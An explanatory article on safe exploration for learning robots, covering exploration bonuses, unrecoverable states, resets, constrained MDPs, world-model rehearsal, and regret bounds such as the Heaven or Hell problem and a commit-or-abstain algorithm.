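# Safe exploration by learning robots: collecting data when the outcomes of actions are unknown

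## Exploratory actions and states a robot cannot leave

Safe exploration is the branch of machine learning that studies how an agent, meaning a system such as a robot that takes actions and observes the results, can learn by trial and error without causing irreversible damage. A robot that learns from experience has to take some actions whose results it cannot predict, and a few of those results are permanent. Engineers have several defences, including the abort condition, a test that stops an action while it is still running. It is hard to determine how far such a test can limit the risk of an action whose outcome nobody has yet seen.

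### The learning loop

*Can a humanoid robot clean your house?* (Frandino, 2026) reports on a San Francisco company that offers humanoid robots as a home-cleaning service. Suppose one of these robots keeps learning on the job. Its *state* at any moment includes where it stands, how its joints are bent, and whether the bucket in its hand is full. It takes an *action*, such as a step or a turn of the wrist, and the outcome is a new state. The robot also receives a *reward*, a number its designers chose to reflect how well the work is going. The *policy* is the rule that picks an action in each state. Reinforcement learning adjusts the policy to increase the total reward.

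The usual mathematical form of this loop is the Markov decision process. Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs*, write it as $(S, A, P, r, \gamma)$: a set of states, a set of actions, the probability $P(s' \mid s, a)$ that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$, a reward function $r(s,a)$, and a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. "Markov" means that the next state depends on the present state and action alone, not on how the robot got there. The aim is a policy $\pi$ that maximises the expected return

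$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t\, r(s_t, a_t)\Big].$$

The robot does not know $P$. If it did, it could calculate the best policy without trying any actions. It has only a record of past transitions, each consisting of a state, the action the robot took there, and the result. This record contains nothing about actions the robot has never taken. A robot that has always mopped with long strokes has no data on short ones, and it will never get any if it only repeats what has worked best so far. Some of its actions therefore have to be *exploratory*, meaning that the robot takes them at least partly to learn what they do.

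### Random exploration and exploration towards uncertainty

The simplest way to pick exploratory actions is at random. Under the epsilon-greedy rule, the robot usually takes the action that currently looks best, but with a small probability $\epsilon$ it picks an action at random. With $\epsilon$ at 0.05 and ten decisions a second, it picks at random about once every two seconds. The rule does not take danger into account. García and Fernández (2015), in *A Comprehensive Survey on Safe Reinforcement Learning*, point out that a high rate of random actions can make a helicopter crash constantly.

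Random actions tend to cancel out, which has the unintended benefit of keeping a robot near its starting point. After a hundred one-centimetre steps, each forward or back at random, a robot is typically about ten centimetres from where it started. A hundred steps in one direction would take it a metre, which could be far enough to send it down a flight of stairs.

The alternative is to send the robot where it has little data. The designer adds an *exploration bonus*, an extra reward for reaching such places. *Learning What Matters* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) sorts these bonuses into two families, those that reward reducing uncertainty and those that reward novelty or surprise. The appeal is efficiency, since real-world interaction is expensive and the robot learns nothing from a trial whose result is fully predictable.

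*InDRiVE* (2025), a method for autonomous driving, quantifies uncertainty by comparing predictions. It uses a world model, a learned model that predicts what follows from an action, and trains several additional predictors on the same recorded experience. These predictors tend to agree where experience is plentiful and differ where it is sparse. The variance among their predictions is used as the reward.

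This measures *epistemic uncertainty*, which comes from lack of data and shrinks as data arrive. The uncertainty of a coin toss is different, because observing more tosses doesn't make the next one easier to predict. *On Efficient Bayesian Exploration in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) points out that a bonus that doesn't distinguish between the two may never fade, so the agent keeps returning to something it can learn nothing more about. A well-designed bonus falls to zero once the agent can predict the local dynamics.

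Experiments with a robot that plugs in a USB connector suggest that such uncertainty estimates track missing data. For *SEVI* (2026), a safety method for robots that learn on real hardware, researchers collected 200 trajectories from a region where the insertion fails. They trained their estimator on 10%, 50% and 100% of these trajectories and tested each version on the same 50 held-out trajectories. Estimated uncertainty fell consistently as the training data grew.

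An agent rewarded for uncertainty therefore seeks out the situations where its predictions are worst. Unfamiliar situations are not always dangerous, but there is reason to expect that they will be in a home, because people keep a new robot away from staircases, boiling pans and small children, so it will have the least data about them.

Mantiuk, Zhou and Wu (2025), in *From Curiosity to Competence*, compared exploration rewards in a simulated grid of floor, walls, slippery ice and deadly lava. One agent received reward for information gain, roughly the amount by which it expected a result to change its model. Over 10,000 steps it discovered more of the grid than any other agent. It also died often, because it kept returning to the ice to learn to predict the random slipping and slid into the lava. Another agent received reward for empowerment, a measure of how much control its actions give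 it over what happens next. It never died or left its starting state. Adding the two rewards together produced a better ratio of discoveries to deaths, but this ratio only makes sense for an agent that can die repeatedly. In this simulation, the agent began a new episode after each death.

The same uncertainty estimate can also serve as a warning. *Active Reachability Learning for Humanoid Recoverability Monitoring* (Feng, Singh and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor that predicts falls. During data collection, an exploration program pushes a simulated humanoid towards states of high uncertainty, which is acceptable because the falls happen in a simulator. Once the monitor runs on the real robot, high uncertainty is grounds for handing control to a balancing policy.

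### Errors, by what it takes to undo them

Most of a learning robot's errors do little harm. It leaves streaks on a window, bumps into a chair, or spills a glass of water on the tiles and mops it up. It loses some time and reward, but it can carry on, and it has recorded another useful piece of data.

Other errors leave the robot in a state that it cannot leave without a person's help. The standard example, from *When to Ask for Help* (2022), is a robot arm that has pushed an object off a table. The arm still works, but it can do nothing useful until someone picks the object up. In the simulations of *Leave no Trace* (2017), an arm can knock a puck outside its workspace and a walking robot can jump off a cliff. The episode then continues with the agent stuck until it calls for a hard reset, which returns the environment to its starting condition. Such errors require human attention, and the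 robot loses working time until the human arrives.

An *unrecoverable state*, which some papers call a trap, is one from which no available sequence of actions returns the agent to normal operation. A robot enters such a state if it falls down the stairs and is damaged beyond repair. A spill on a tiled floor is a nuisance, but it becomes unrecoverable if the liquid runs into a power strip and starts a fire. For a household robot, "normal operation" has to include the state of the household, because a robot that has badly injured someone may still be in working order, but no action can undo the injury.

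Whether a robot can recover from a state depends partly on what help is available. A broken gripper is a routine repair if a technician has the part, but the damage is permanent if nobody can reach the robot. Recovery also depends on the robot's own skill. Feng and colleagues count a state as recoverable if one particular balancing policy would return the humanoid to a stationary, balanced pose within three seconds. With a better balancing policy, more states would count as recoverable.

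A robot may also be unable to see the boundary between states it can leave and states it cannot. Feng and colleagues note that, at the moment of contact, a slipping foot and a firm step can be nearly identical states with completely different outcomes. Some permanent damage is also undramatic. Kushwaha and colleagues give the example of exceeding the torque limits on a robot's motors, which can ruin the hardware even if it happens only once.

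### Why the evidence comes too late

A learner finds out that an action is bad by taking it and recording what happened. This works well for errors the robot can repair, but direct evidence that an action is ruinous comes only after the damage is done. The manufacturer may be able to use the record of a wrecked robot to protect the next one, but not to protect the first robot or anyone it injured. García and Fernández point out that under random exploration an agent has to visit an undesirable state before it can label that state undesirable, and that such visits often end in traps or injury. They conclude that in high-risk environments no agent can avoid these states completely without knowledge from outside its own experience.

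Published results in reinforcement learning seldom show the difficulty, because most experiments rely on resets. Training runs in episodes, and after each one the simulator restores everything, including anything the agent broke. Sharma, Xu and colleagues (2021) report in *Autonomous Reinforcement Learning* that a typical setup resets every 100 to 1,000 steps, or every few seconds to few minutes of operation, over thousands or millions of trials. For a robot learning to clean a home, they think it might be reasonable to arrange one human intervention every few hours or days, which is one per 100,000 to 1,000,000 steps. *The Ingredients of Real-World Robotic Reinforcement Learning* (2020) observes that natural open-world settings provide no resets.

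The effect of resets is easy to see in the mathematics. Sharma and colleagues model occasional interventions by changing the transition probabilities to

$$\tilde{P}(\cdot \mid s, a) = (1-\delta)\,P(\cdot \mid s, a) + \delta\,\rho(\cdot),$$

where $\rho$ is the distribution of starting states and $\delta$ is the chance of a reset at each step. For any $\delta$ above zero, every state leads back to a starting state sooner or later, after $1/\delta$ steps on average. The model then contains no unrecoverable states. A fall down the stairs costs the rest of one episode.

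Much of the theory assumes that the environment is *ergodic*, meaning that a suitable policy can get from any state to any other. In *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020) note that in such an environment "every mistake can be recovered from", and they prove how badly some thorough explorers fare without that assumption.

Sharma and colleagues also trained a standard algorithm on a simulated running cheetah and a simulated fish that swims to targets, with resets every 1,000 to 200,000 steps. Performance dropped sharply as resets became rarer. A change to the learning update fixed this for the cheetah, but the fish still got worse, since it has to undo each success before it can practise again. On a task where an arm inserts a peg, methods without frequent resets scored between 0 and 0.02 out of 1, while an algorithm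 with frequent resets scored 1. On a table-tidying task, however, the best of the low-reset methods outscored the algorithm with frequent resets.

Those scores measure skill rather than damage, so where the agents went is more relevant to safety. Frequent resets kept them close to the starting and goal positions. Without frequent resets, a simulated gripper drifted into the corners of its table and a four-legged robot wandered far from its goals. An experimenter who resets often therefore also keeps the agent out of unfamiliar states, perhaps unintentionally.

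### Safe exploration as a named problem

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) lists risky exploration among five research problems about accidents in machine learning, and calls it arguably the most studied of the five. The paper's running example is a fictional office-cleaning robot, which should experiment with ways of mopping but should not put a wet mop in an electrical outlet. The paper separates this problem from accidents caused by giving a system the wrong objective. A robot with the right objective could still make this mistake by acting on too little data.

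"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" notes that common exploration rules make no attempt to avoid danger. These include epsilon-greedy, which sometimes picks an action at random, and R-max, which treats unexplored actions optimistically. The paper suggests that strategies that follow one coherent plan over a long stretch could do more harm than random actions. A robot that takes a hundred steps in one direction, for example, is more likely to reach the stairs than one that takes a hundred steps in random directions.

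Engineers at the time often handled these dangers with hand-written rules. A learning helicopter, for example, might carry a fixed override that spins the propellers to gain altitude whenever it comes too close to the ground. Amodei and colleagues accepted that this works when only a few things can go wrong and the designers know them all beforehand, but objected that the list of possible failures becomes too long to write down as agents move into more complex settings. They were more hopeful about prior knowledge, and remarked that somebody who wants to learn about tigers needs to know very little to see that buying a book is safer than buying a tiger. The analogy works because everyone already knows roughly what tigers do, whereas a robot with no experience of electrical outlets has to get the equivalent knowledge from somewhere.

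The most common formal treatment today is the *constrained* Markov decision process, which Eitan Altman introduced in 1999. It adds a cost $c(s,a)$ to the reward, for instance 1 for a fall and 0 otherwise. The goal is to find the policy with the highest return among those that keep the expected total cost, $J_c(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_\pi[\sum_t \gamma^t c(s_t,a_t)]$, at or below a limit $d$. This limit applies only to an average. If it is one fall per hundred cleaning sessions, ignoring discounting, a robot with an independent 1% chance of a fall in each session meets it but has about a 63% chance of falling at least once in the first hundred. *Safe Learning in Robotics* (Brunke, Greeff and colleagues, 2021) therefore puts expected-cost limits in the weakest of three levels of safety, below constraints that hold with a set probability and constraints that always hold. It also requires safety during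 learning, not only from the finished policy. A common method for solving the constrained problem subtracts the cost, multiplied by a penalty weight, from the reward, and raises the weight when the estimated cost exceeds the limit. This does not by itself make learning safe, because if the estimate comes only from the robot's own experience, the robot has to fall before the weight increases.

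## Deciding whether the data must come from the real robot

If a robot can learn the consequences of a fall only by falling, its operators have good reason to get the data elsewhere. They can use records of what people and other robots have done, or let the robot practise in a simulator or in a world model learned from earlier data. Each of these substitutes omits some information, and sometimes only the real robot can supply it.

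### What each source can reveal

Using recorded data adds no new risk. The data show how real objects responded to real actions, including effects that no engineer would have thought to program. But they cover only the actions somebody chose to take. *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* (2026) describes existing datasets as heavily biased towards successful demonstrations, with few failures or off-target contacts. Recordings of robots safely carrying full buckets, for example, contain almost nothing about what happens when the grip slips.

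A simulated robot can fall down the stairs a million times without damage. The simulator calculates each outcome from equations for gravity, contact and friction, but the calculations are approximate. *The Reality Gap in Robotics* (2025), a survey, attributes the mismatch between simulated and real behaviour to these approximations. Real motors respond slightly late and real floors can have wet patches, so a policy that relies on instant responses or a dry floor can fail on a real robot. One remedy is domain randomisation, which varies quantities such as friction and mass during training so that the policy has to work under many conditions. The survey finds that this and other techniques have overcome the gap in many projects, but that problems persist. Randomisation also covers only what the engineer thought to vary. If the simulator doesn't model what happens when water runs into a power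 strip, changing its settings won't produce the fire that could result.

A world model learns its physics from data, often from video, so nobody has to write equations for towels or liquids. It can predict the result of an action the robot has not taken. The accuracy of the prediction depends on whether the training data contained anything similar.

Exploration on the real robot is the only one of the four that yields new facts about this particular robot and the objects around it. Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026), in *Physical AI*, point out that an image can show an object's shape while leaving its mass and friction uncertain, and that a small push can reveal how it responds to force. They add that real attempts use up time, equipment, energy and often human effort, and that a failure may damage an object or leave the robot unable to continue its plan. A push takes about as little time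 and effort as any exploratory action, but it is still a bad idea if the object is a glass at the edge of a table.

### What unattended play adds

*PlayWorld* (Yin, Mei and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct evidence on the value of exploratory data. The researchers let a robot arm play with objects on a table and trained a video world model on the recordings. A vision-language model, which takes images and text and produces text, receives a picture of the table and proposes a task such as "push the object forward". A vision-language-action policy, which turns camera images and an instruction into motor commands, then attempts the task. Small changes of wording, such as an unusual verb, make this policy behave quite differently, so the researchers had the vision-language model deliberately vary its wording. The recordings include many more missed grasps, slips and collisions than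 human demonstrations do.

Limits on each joint prevent drastic motions, and the arm must stay within a conservative workspace. The vision-language model also checks whether an object is drifting out of reach and, if it is, instructs the policy to bring it back. With these restraints, the system ran for up to eight hours at a time with nobody supervising.

Yin and colleagues compared world models trained on different data by having them predict more than 500 real video clips, which human annotators had sorted by what happened in them. The error below is LPIPS, which uses a neural network to measure how different the predicted and real images look.

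| Training data | Successes | Missed grasps | Slips | Collisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human demonstrations, 6 hours | 0.084 | 0.080 | 0.090 | 0.086 |
| Human play, 6 hours | 0.086 | 0.071 | 0.088 | 0.080 |
| Robot play, 6 hours | 0.082 | 0.066 | 0.078 | 0.074 |
| Robot play, 30 hours | 0.071 | 0.064 | 0.072 | 0.076 |

Training on six hours of robot play gave an error about 18% lower on missed grasps, 13% lower on slips and 14% lower on collisions than training on six hours of human demonstrations, but only 2% lower on successes. The play data helped most with failures, where the demonstrations were least useful. Increasing the play data from 6 to 30 hours helped less with failures, cutting the error by another 8% on slips and 3% on missed grasps, while the error on collisions rose slightly. Training on common motions first and rare ones later reduced the collision error to 0.072, which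 suggests that the rare events had been hard to learn because ordinary motion dominated the data.

Image similarity is an indirect measure, since a prediction can look nearly right and still get the outcome wrong. The most common error of the comparison models was "hallucinated success", in which the predicted video shows the robot completing a task that it failed in reality. As a more direct test, the researchers ran each of 18 policies 20 times on the real robot and 50 times inside the world model. The play-trained model's predicted success rates correlated with the real ones at 0.88. The model is therefore useful for estimating how often a policy will fail at stacking blocks, but not very useful for predicting an accident that happens once in ten thousand attempts, because 20 real trials would almost never include one.

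The designers considered having the robot seek out whatever its world model was most uncertain about. They rejected this because the uncertainty estimates of a constantly updated video model can be unstable during execution and can drift in ways that complicate monitoring and safety. Rewording commands keeps the arm close to motions the policy already makes. This is probably safer, but the data contain less about unfamiliar actions.

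Yin and colleagues write that their restraints work well in practice, but they don't report how often the restraints took effect, how often a person stepped in, or whether anything broke. The main experiments used a bowl, a carrot, a toy polar bear, two blocks and a towel, so little could break. Much of the safety may have come from that choice of objects, and we don't know how well the same restraints would work on a table with glasses and a lit candle.

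### 77,000 attempts in office buildings

*AutoRT* (Ahn, Dwibedi and colleagues, 2024) describes an older and much larger project, in which Google DeepMind used 53 robots among people in four office buildings and collected about 77,000 episodes over seven months. Most of the robots were arms on mobile bases that drove around looking for objects to handle. A vision-language model described each scene, and a language model proposed tasks. A second language-model step rejected unsuitable tasks and assigned the others to one of three ways of collecting data.

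A hand-written picking program ran 73,293 of the episodes and succeeded in 21%. People controlling a robot remotely ran 3,060 and succeeded in 82%. RT-2, a learned policy, ran 936 and succeeded in 4.7%. The researchers attributed RT-2's low success rate to rooms and objects very different from those in its training data. At these rates, roughly 59,000 attempts failed, but the autonomous episodes still had some value for training. After further training on the full dataset, an older policy picked up objects at unfamiliar heights in 3 of 24 attempts. It had succeeded in none before, and it also succeeded in none when trained on only the remotely controlled episodes.

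The language model worked under written rules. A robot may not injure a human being, must protect itself unless that conflicts with the first rule, and must obey orders unless that conflicts with either. It must not attempt tasks involving people, animals, sharp objects or electrical devices, or lift anything heavier than a book. In a sample of 259 proposed tasks, Ahn and colleagues judged 31 unsafe or infeasible. The filter caught 17 of them, and human operators refused the other 14, which were all meant for remote control.

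The researchers supplemented the rules with other safeguards. Every robot paused if the force on its joints exceeded a threshold, and each had a physical emergency stop button. At least one person had to keep all the robots in sight unless a barrier closed off the workspace. Staff removed objects that a robot could not handle safely. One supervisor watched three to five mobile robots, or up to eight stationary ones. This supervision gets weaker if several robots need attention at once.

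The force threshold is a simple abort condition. It can end a collision early, but the robot has to hit something before it triggers.

With so many failed attempts, Ahn and colleagues could have produced unusually good evidence about how often exploration does damage, but they give no count of force pauses, emergency stops, breakages or injuries. If they had recorded no serious accidents in 77,000 independent attempts, the data would have supported, with 95% confidence, a serious accident rate below about one in 26,000 attempts. That limit would have applied only to supervised robots in rooms where somebody had already removed the dangerous objects.

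### Practising inside a world model

*SafeDojo* (2026) describes a way to keep the dangerous part of learning off the real robot. From a given scene, the policy proposes 16 candidate motions, and a video world model predicts the frames that would follow from each. One classifier scores the frames for task success, and a second, the safety head, estimates the probability of touching an obstacle at every step. Training favours motions that have a high task score after a penalty for predicted contact is subtracted. The penalty weight rises whenever the average predicted contact exceeds a limit, as in the constrained methods described earlier, but here the collisions happen only in the world model's predictions.

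The world model learned about collisions from an ordinary simulator. For each group of four tasks, the researchers trained it on 1,500 trajectories, half of which contained a collision. To adapt the system to a real arm, they added 50 collision-free demonstrations per task and no unsafe real data. A comparison method that learned by trial and error in the simulator produced 4,282 unsafe trajectories on one group of tasks, nearly six times the 750 used to train the world model.

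On the real arm, with a box in the way, the trained policy completed 38 of 50 trials, 35 of them without touching the box. A policy that had only imitated collision-free demonstrations completed 5 without contact, and the best competing method completed 18. These differences are large, but the exact figures are uncertain because each task had only ten trials. *SafeDojo* also doesn't report the number of collisions in the 12 failed trials, which matters more for safety than the number of successes without contact.

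The simulated results suggest that the method's advantage is limited to obstacle placements like those in training. With those placements, the policy completed 53% of its attempts without a collision, against 45% for the best rival. When the researchers moved the obstacles to new positions along the path, the two methods tied at just under 50%. The safety head also classifies contact only as yes or no, so brushing against a box counts the same as knocking it over. It predicts only one hazard, which the designers chose and labelled in advance.

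### Where a world model gets its failures

A world model is attractive because it lets the robot avoid real failures, but it predicts failures badly if its training data contain few of them. *World Models Dream of Success* (2026) found that a world model trained on a standard set of successful demonstrations predicted success for 80% of 484 simulated actions that had failed. On a physical arm, the figure was 90%.

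The error is in the dangerous direction, and training inside the model can make it worse, because a policy that gets its reward from predictions will tend towards actions whose results the model overrates. Yin and colleagues saw this in some policies, which kept improving inside the world model with prolonged training while their real success rate fell. They suggest checking against real trials to decide when to stop. SOOPER, a safe-exploration method that plans in a learned model, has to allow for the same kind of error.

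*World Models Dream of Success* reduced its model's false predictions of success by altering successful motions by varying amounts, executing the altered versions in simulation or on hardware, and adding the results to the training data. Predictions of success for failed actions dropped to an average of 38% in simulation and to 33% on the physical arm. These deliberate failures also helped the model separate successes from failures more than the same number of failures from a policy's own attempts did. The gap between the values it assigned to successes and to failures was 0.124 with deliberate failures and 0.014 with the policy's own. But someone still had to carry out the failing actions. This is also true of *WorldLine* (2026), which collected missed grasps, slips and unintended collisions in controlled robot runs, and of *FailureGen* (2026), which generates many synthetic failures from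 a limited set of recorded ones.

Simulated failures can partly replace real ones as training data. In *Beyond the Happy Path*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026) first tested how well five existing world models predict the movement of objects. The best model's error was only 10.4% lower than that of a baseline predicting that nothing moves, and two models did worse than the baseline. Training on simulated manipulation failures then improved predictions on videos of real failures, because dropped objects behave similarly enough in both settings.

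A laboratory can repeat all of these failures without serious harm, on hardware or in a simulator that already models them. Nobody has a dataset of the many ways a household robot might start a fire, and there is no reason to expect a model to infer them from examples of robots dropping carrots.

### Dry runs and rollbacks

A software agent that edits files can work on a copy first, and an operator can restore a backup if the edit goes wrong. One argument holds that physical robots lose these protections, because a simulation may not match the house where the robot works, and nobody can pause a falling pan while a supervisor decides what to do. Alt, Burns-Mill and Nelson write more cautiously that embodiment "may make rollback, sandboxing and shut-off much harder".

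Robots can undo some of their own work. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *RADAR*, have a vision-language model plan each task together with its reverse, undoing the last step first. If the robot has put a cube in a box and closed the lid, it opens the lid before taking out the cube. The weakness is that errors compound, because a full cycle succeeds only if both halves do:

$$p_{\text{total}} \approx p_{\text{forward}} \times p_{\text{reverse}}.$$

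If the task and its reset each succeed 90% of the time, a full cycle succeeds 81% of the time, and ten cycles in a row succeed about 12% of the time. When a reset fails, the system treats the altered scene as a new starting point and plans another task, so data collection continues without restoring the original scene. Wang and colleagues call fully reliable resetting an open challenge. Their published success rates come from simulated tests in which the simulator restored the scene between attempts.

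Better engineering could raise those percentages, but the main limit would remain because some actions can't be reversed. A robot can reopen a box or unfold a towel, but it can't restore a broken glass. Physical rollback therefore can't undo the errors that make exploration dangerous.

The argument is weaker on dry runs. The 0.88 correlation between predicted and real success rates and the real-arm results of *SafeDojo* show that rehearsing in a learned model can give useful information about common failures. Robots can also have sandboxes, such as a table of soft toys behind a barrier. Software agents can't always undo their actions either, since nobody can unsend an email or recall a leaked password. But a software operator can often list the irreversible commands beforehand and require approval for them, whereas a robot may not know which push will topple a vase.

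Whether the data must come from the real robot depends mostly on how bad the worst plausible result is and whether the physics behind it is already known. To learn how slippery a particular plastic cup is, the real robot should push it, since the cup is unlikely to break. A fall down the stairs should be simulated, because the damage would be severe and the mechanics are familiar. The decision is hardest when an action in someone's home could do permanent harm and no dataset or simulator covers it. More data from elsewhere may not show what the action would do, and a real trial is justified only if the operator can assume something about the outcome beforehand.

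## What must be assumed before an unknown action can be called safe

If an operator has no data on an action and cannot simulate it, they can call it safe only by relying on an assumption. A proof with just two actions shows that no learning algorithm removes this need.

### Heaven or Hell

Suppose a robot faces two closed doors that look the same. One leads to its charging station and years of useful work, and the other to a steep staircase that the robot will fall down as soon as it goes through. Hutter (2000) describes an abstract version of this choice in *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity*. The agent's first output is 0 or 1. One output leads to heaven, where the agent receives a reward of 1 at every step, and the other leads to hell, where it receives 0 at every step whatever it does. The right output is 0 in world A and 1 in world B. Plaut,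 Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025) call this the "Heaven or Hell" problem in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*.

Theorists usually score a learner by its *regret*. This is the total reward that the best policy would expect to collect over $T$ steps, given full knowledge of the environment, minus the total that the learner expects to collect:

$$\mathrm{Reg}(T) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{T} r_t\Big] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{T} r_t\Big].$$

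Regret is *linear* if it grows in proportion to $T$, as it does for a robot that loses the same amount at every step. It is *sublinear* if the average regret per step, $\mathrm{Reg}(T)/T$, shrinks to zero as $T$ grows. A guarantee that a learner will do well normally means a guarantee of sublinear regret.

No agent can have that guarantee in Heaven or Hell. The agent makes its first choice before it has observed anything, so its probability $p$ of choosing 0 is the same in both worlds. In world A it goes to hell with probability $1-p$, so its expected regret is $(1-p)T$. In world B its expected regret is $pT$. These add up to $T$, so the expected regret is at least $T/2$ in one of the worlds. An agent that tosses a coin has an expected regret of $T/2$ in both, and any other value of $p$ makes one of them worse. More computing power doesn't help, because the agent has no data when it chooses.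 After the first step it knows which world it is in, but it can no longer move between heaven and hell.

A robot might open a door slightly to check for a staircase. That works only if opening the door is harmless and the robot can recognise a staircase, and both are assumptions. A robot that starts with some knowledge of this kind can still explore safely.

*Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) uses a version in which the agent could do well without exploring. Action $a$ gives a reward of 1 for as long as the agent keeps taking it, but taking $b$ once leads to a state where the reward is 0 forever. A second environment swaps $a$ and $b$. Every algorithm has linear regret in at least one of the two. Kosoy calls the zero-reward state a trap, meaning a state that forces regret to grow linearly once the agent has reached it. A trap differs slightly from an unrecoverable state. A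 robot locked in a room where it still earned full reward could not return to normal operation, but it would have no regret.

Even with plenty of data, a robot can also fail to tell two worlds apart if its world model discards the difference. *Contingency Planning with Latent World Models under Irreversible Outcomes* (Chowdhury, Sakib and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a robot that can reach its goal in 10 time steps by crossing ice. Half the time it falls through and uses up the whole 50-step episode, so crossing takes 30 steps on average, while a detour takes 20. A world model trained to minimise squared error predicts the mean of the two outcomes, a position somewhere between crossing and falling. It never predicts a fall, so a planner that relies on it will cross the ice. Chowdhury and colleagues instead sample several possible outcomes for each plan. Their system learns that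 a fall is irreversible because no recorded episode leads back out of the hole. The recordings of falls it needs came from simulated tasks.

### Committing or abstaining

A robot that can refuse to act seems better off than the one at the doors. *Learning When Not to Learn* (Liaw and Plaut, 2026) works out how much this option helps. In each round $t$, the agent observes an input $x_t$, a list of $n$ numbers describing the situation. It then either *commits*, which means running a policy it already has, or *abstains*. Abstaining always gives a reward of 0 and doesn't reveal what reward committing would have given. Committing gives a reward of $r(x_t, 1)$, which is at most 1 but has no lower limit, because one action can do enormous harm but rarely brings an enormous benefit.

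The agent is not completely ignorant. The origin, $x = 0$, stands for the most familiar situation, and committing there has a positive reward. The distance $\|x\|$ from the origin measures how unfamiliar an input is. For a robot that has learned to carry full cups, $x$ might be the difference between an object's weight and that of a cup. Liaw and Plaut also make a smoothness assumption. For some known constant $L$, the Lipschitz constant,

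$$|r(x,1) - r(x',1)| \le L\,\|x - x'\|,$$

so similar inputs have similar rewards. The inputs are independent draws from one distribution, and the observed rewards contain some random noise. Writing $y_t = 1$ for committing and $y_t = 0$ for abstaining, the regret is

$$\mathrm{Reg}(T) = \sum_{t=1}^{T}\Big(\max\{0,\; r(x_t,1)\} - r(x_t, y_t)\Big).$$

In this model, the agent's actions don't affect later inputs, so the agent can't get stuck in a state. An irreparable error is a loss too large to make up in the remaining rounds.

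Theorem 4.1 concerns agents that commit in the first round whatever the input. Many standard algorithms do this, since they begin by trying every option once. The theorem applies when the expected distance $\mathbb{E}\|x\|$ is infinite, which can happen even when every distance is finite. For example, if the distance is 2 with probability 1/2, 4 with probability 1/4, 8 with probability 1/8 and so on, each possibility adds 1 to the expected distance, so the sum is infinite.

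The proof uses the reward function $r(x,1) = 1 - L\|x\|$, which equals 1 at the origin and falls as steeply as the smoothness assumption allows. An agent that commits in the first round receives $1 - L\|x_1\|$, when it could have had 0 by abstaining. Its regret in that round is therefore at least $L\|x_1\| - 1$, and the expected value of this is

$$L\,\mathbb{E}\|x\| - 1 = \infty.$$

Later rounds cannot reduce the total regret, because the regret of a round is never negative. The same argument works for an agent that commits with some fixed probability, or that waits a fixed number of rounds before it starts committing blindly.

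The proof shows how a few rare, extreme situations can dominate the expected loss of an agent that ignores unfamiliarity. Its literal conclusion doesn't apply to household robots, because they can't do infinite damage. The theorem also doesn't apply if extreme inputs are rare enough for the expected distance to be finite.

Theorem 4.2 shows that caution can fail too. Suppose every input lies at distance $T$ from the origin, so the agent never sees a familiar input. Two possible reward functions are $r^+(x,1) = 1$ and $r^-(x,1) = 1 - L\|x\|$. Both satisfy the smoothness assumption and equal 1 at the origin, so the agent can't tell beforehand which one it faces. It should always commit under $r^+$, but always abstain under $r^-$ if $T$ is larger than $1/L$.

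Now let a coin toss decide which function is the true one. Until the agent commits for the first time, all its rewards are 0 under either function, so it has learned nothing. If it does commit at some point, there is a probability of 1/2 that the true function is $r^-$ and that this one action costs $LT - 1$. If it never commits, there is a probability of 1/2 that the true function is $r^+$ and that it has missed a reward of 1 in every round. The expected regret, averaged over the coin toss, is therefore at least

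$$\min\left(\frac{LT-1}{2},\; \frac{T}{2}\right),$$

which grows in proportion to $T$. At least one of the two functions must give a regret that large. With $L = 1$ and $T = 1{,}000$, committing even once has an expected cost of at least 499.5, and never committing has an expected cost of 500.

This is the Heaven or Hell problem with an added option to abstain. The agent can avoid hell by always abstaining, but then it can't find out that acting would have led to heaven. The smoothness assumption doesn't help because the inputs are too far from any familiar ones.

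The proof relies on inputs that get more distant as the run gets longer, which lets the possible loss grow too. If the possible loss were fixed, enough good rounds would outweigh it. Liaw and Plaut acknowledge that errors in their model are therefore irreparable only for a given $T$. A destroyed robot has no later rounds in which to recover its loss, so the model understates the problem in that respect.

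### An algorithm that explores only near what it knows

Between these two results there is room for a cautious learner. The algorithm of Liaw and Plaut works as follows:

1. Draw a ball of radius $\ln T$ around the origin, and abstain on every input outside it.
2. Divide the ball into small cubes with sides of length $w = T^{-1/(n+2)}$.
3. For each cube, record the average reward $\hat\mu$ from committing there, and a margin $\gamma$ for chance error that shrinks as the number of commitments grows.
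4. Commit in a cube unless $\hat\mu + \gamma + L\sqrt{n}\,w < 0$, which means that even a generous estimate of the reward is negative. From then on, abstain in that cube.

The term $L\sqrt{n}\,w$ accounts for differences in reward within a cube. Two points in the same cube are at most $\sqrt{n}\,w$ apart, so by smoothness their rewards differ by at most $L\sqrt{n}\,w$.

Inside the ball, the algorithm commits in every untested cube and stops only once the evidence shows harm. The smoothness assumption limits the damage, because the reward at distance $d$ can be no lower than the reward at the origin minus $Ld$. With $T = 500{,}000$, the radius is about 13, so a single commitment can lose at most about $13L$, and the algorithm may accept many such losses. The radius comes from balancing terms in the regret bound and doesn't depend on what a particular robot might break. It also grows with the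 length of the run, so longer runs allow larger single losses. To protect a particular robot, an operator would have to set the radius from the largest loss they could tolerate.

Liaw and Plaut prove that the expected regret is at most a constant multiple of the sum of two costs. The cost of learning inside the ball is

$$C_{\text{learn}} = (\ln T)^{n+1}\; T^{\,1-1/(n+2)}\;(\sigma^2 + L),$$

where $\sigma^2$ measures the noise. The cost of abstaining outside the ball is at most 1 per round, which gives

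$$C_{\text{abstain}} = \bar\nu(\ln T)\cdot T,$$

where $\bar\nu(R)$ is the probability that an input lies at distance $R$ or more. For any fixed distribution of inputs, $\bar\nu(\ln T)$ shrinks to zero as $T$ grows, so the whole bound is sublinear. In the construction for Theorem 4.2 every input is outside the ball, $\bar\nu(\ln T)$ equals 1, and the bound becomes linear, as it must.

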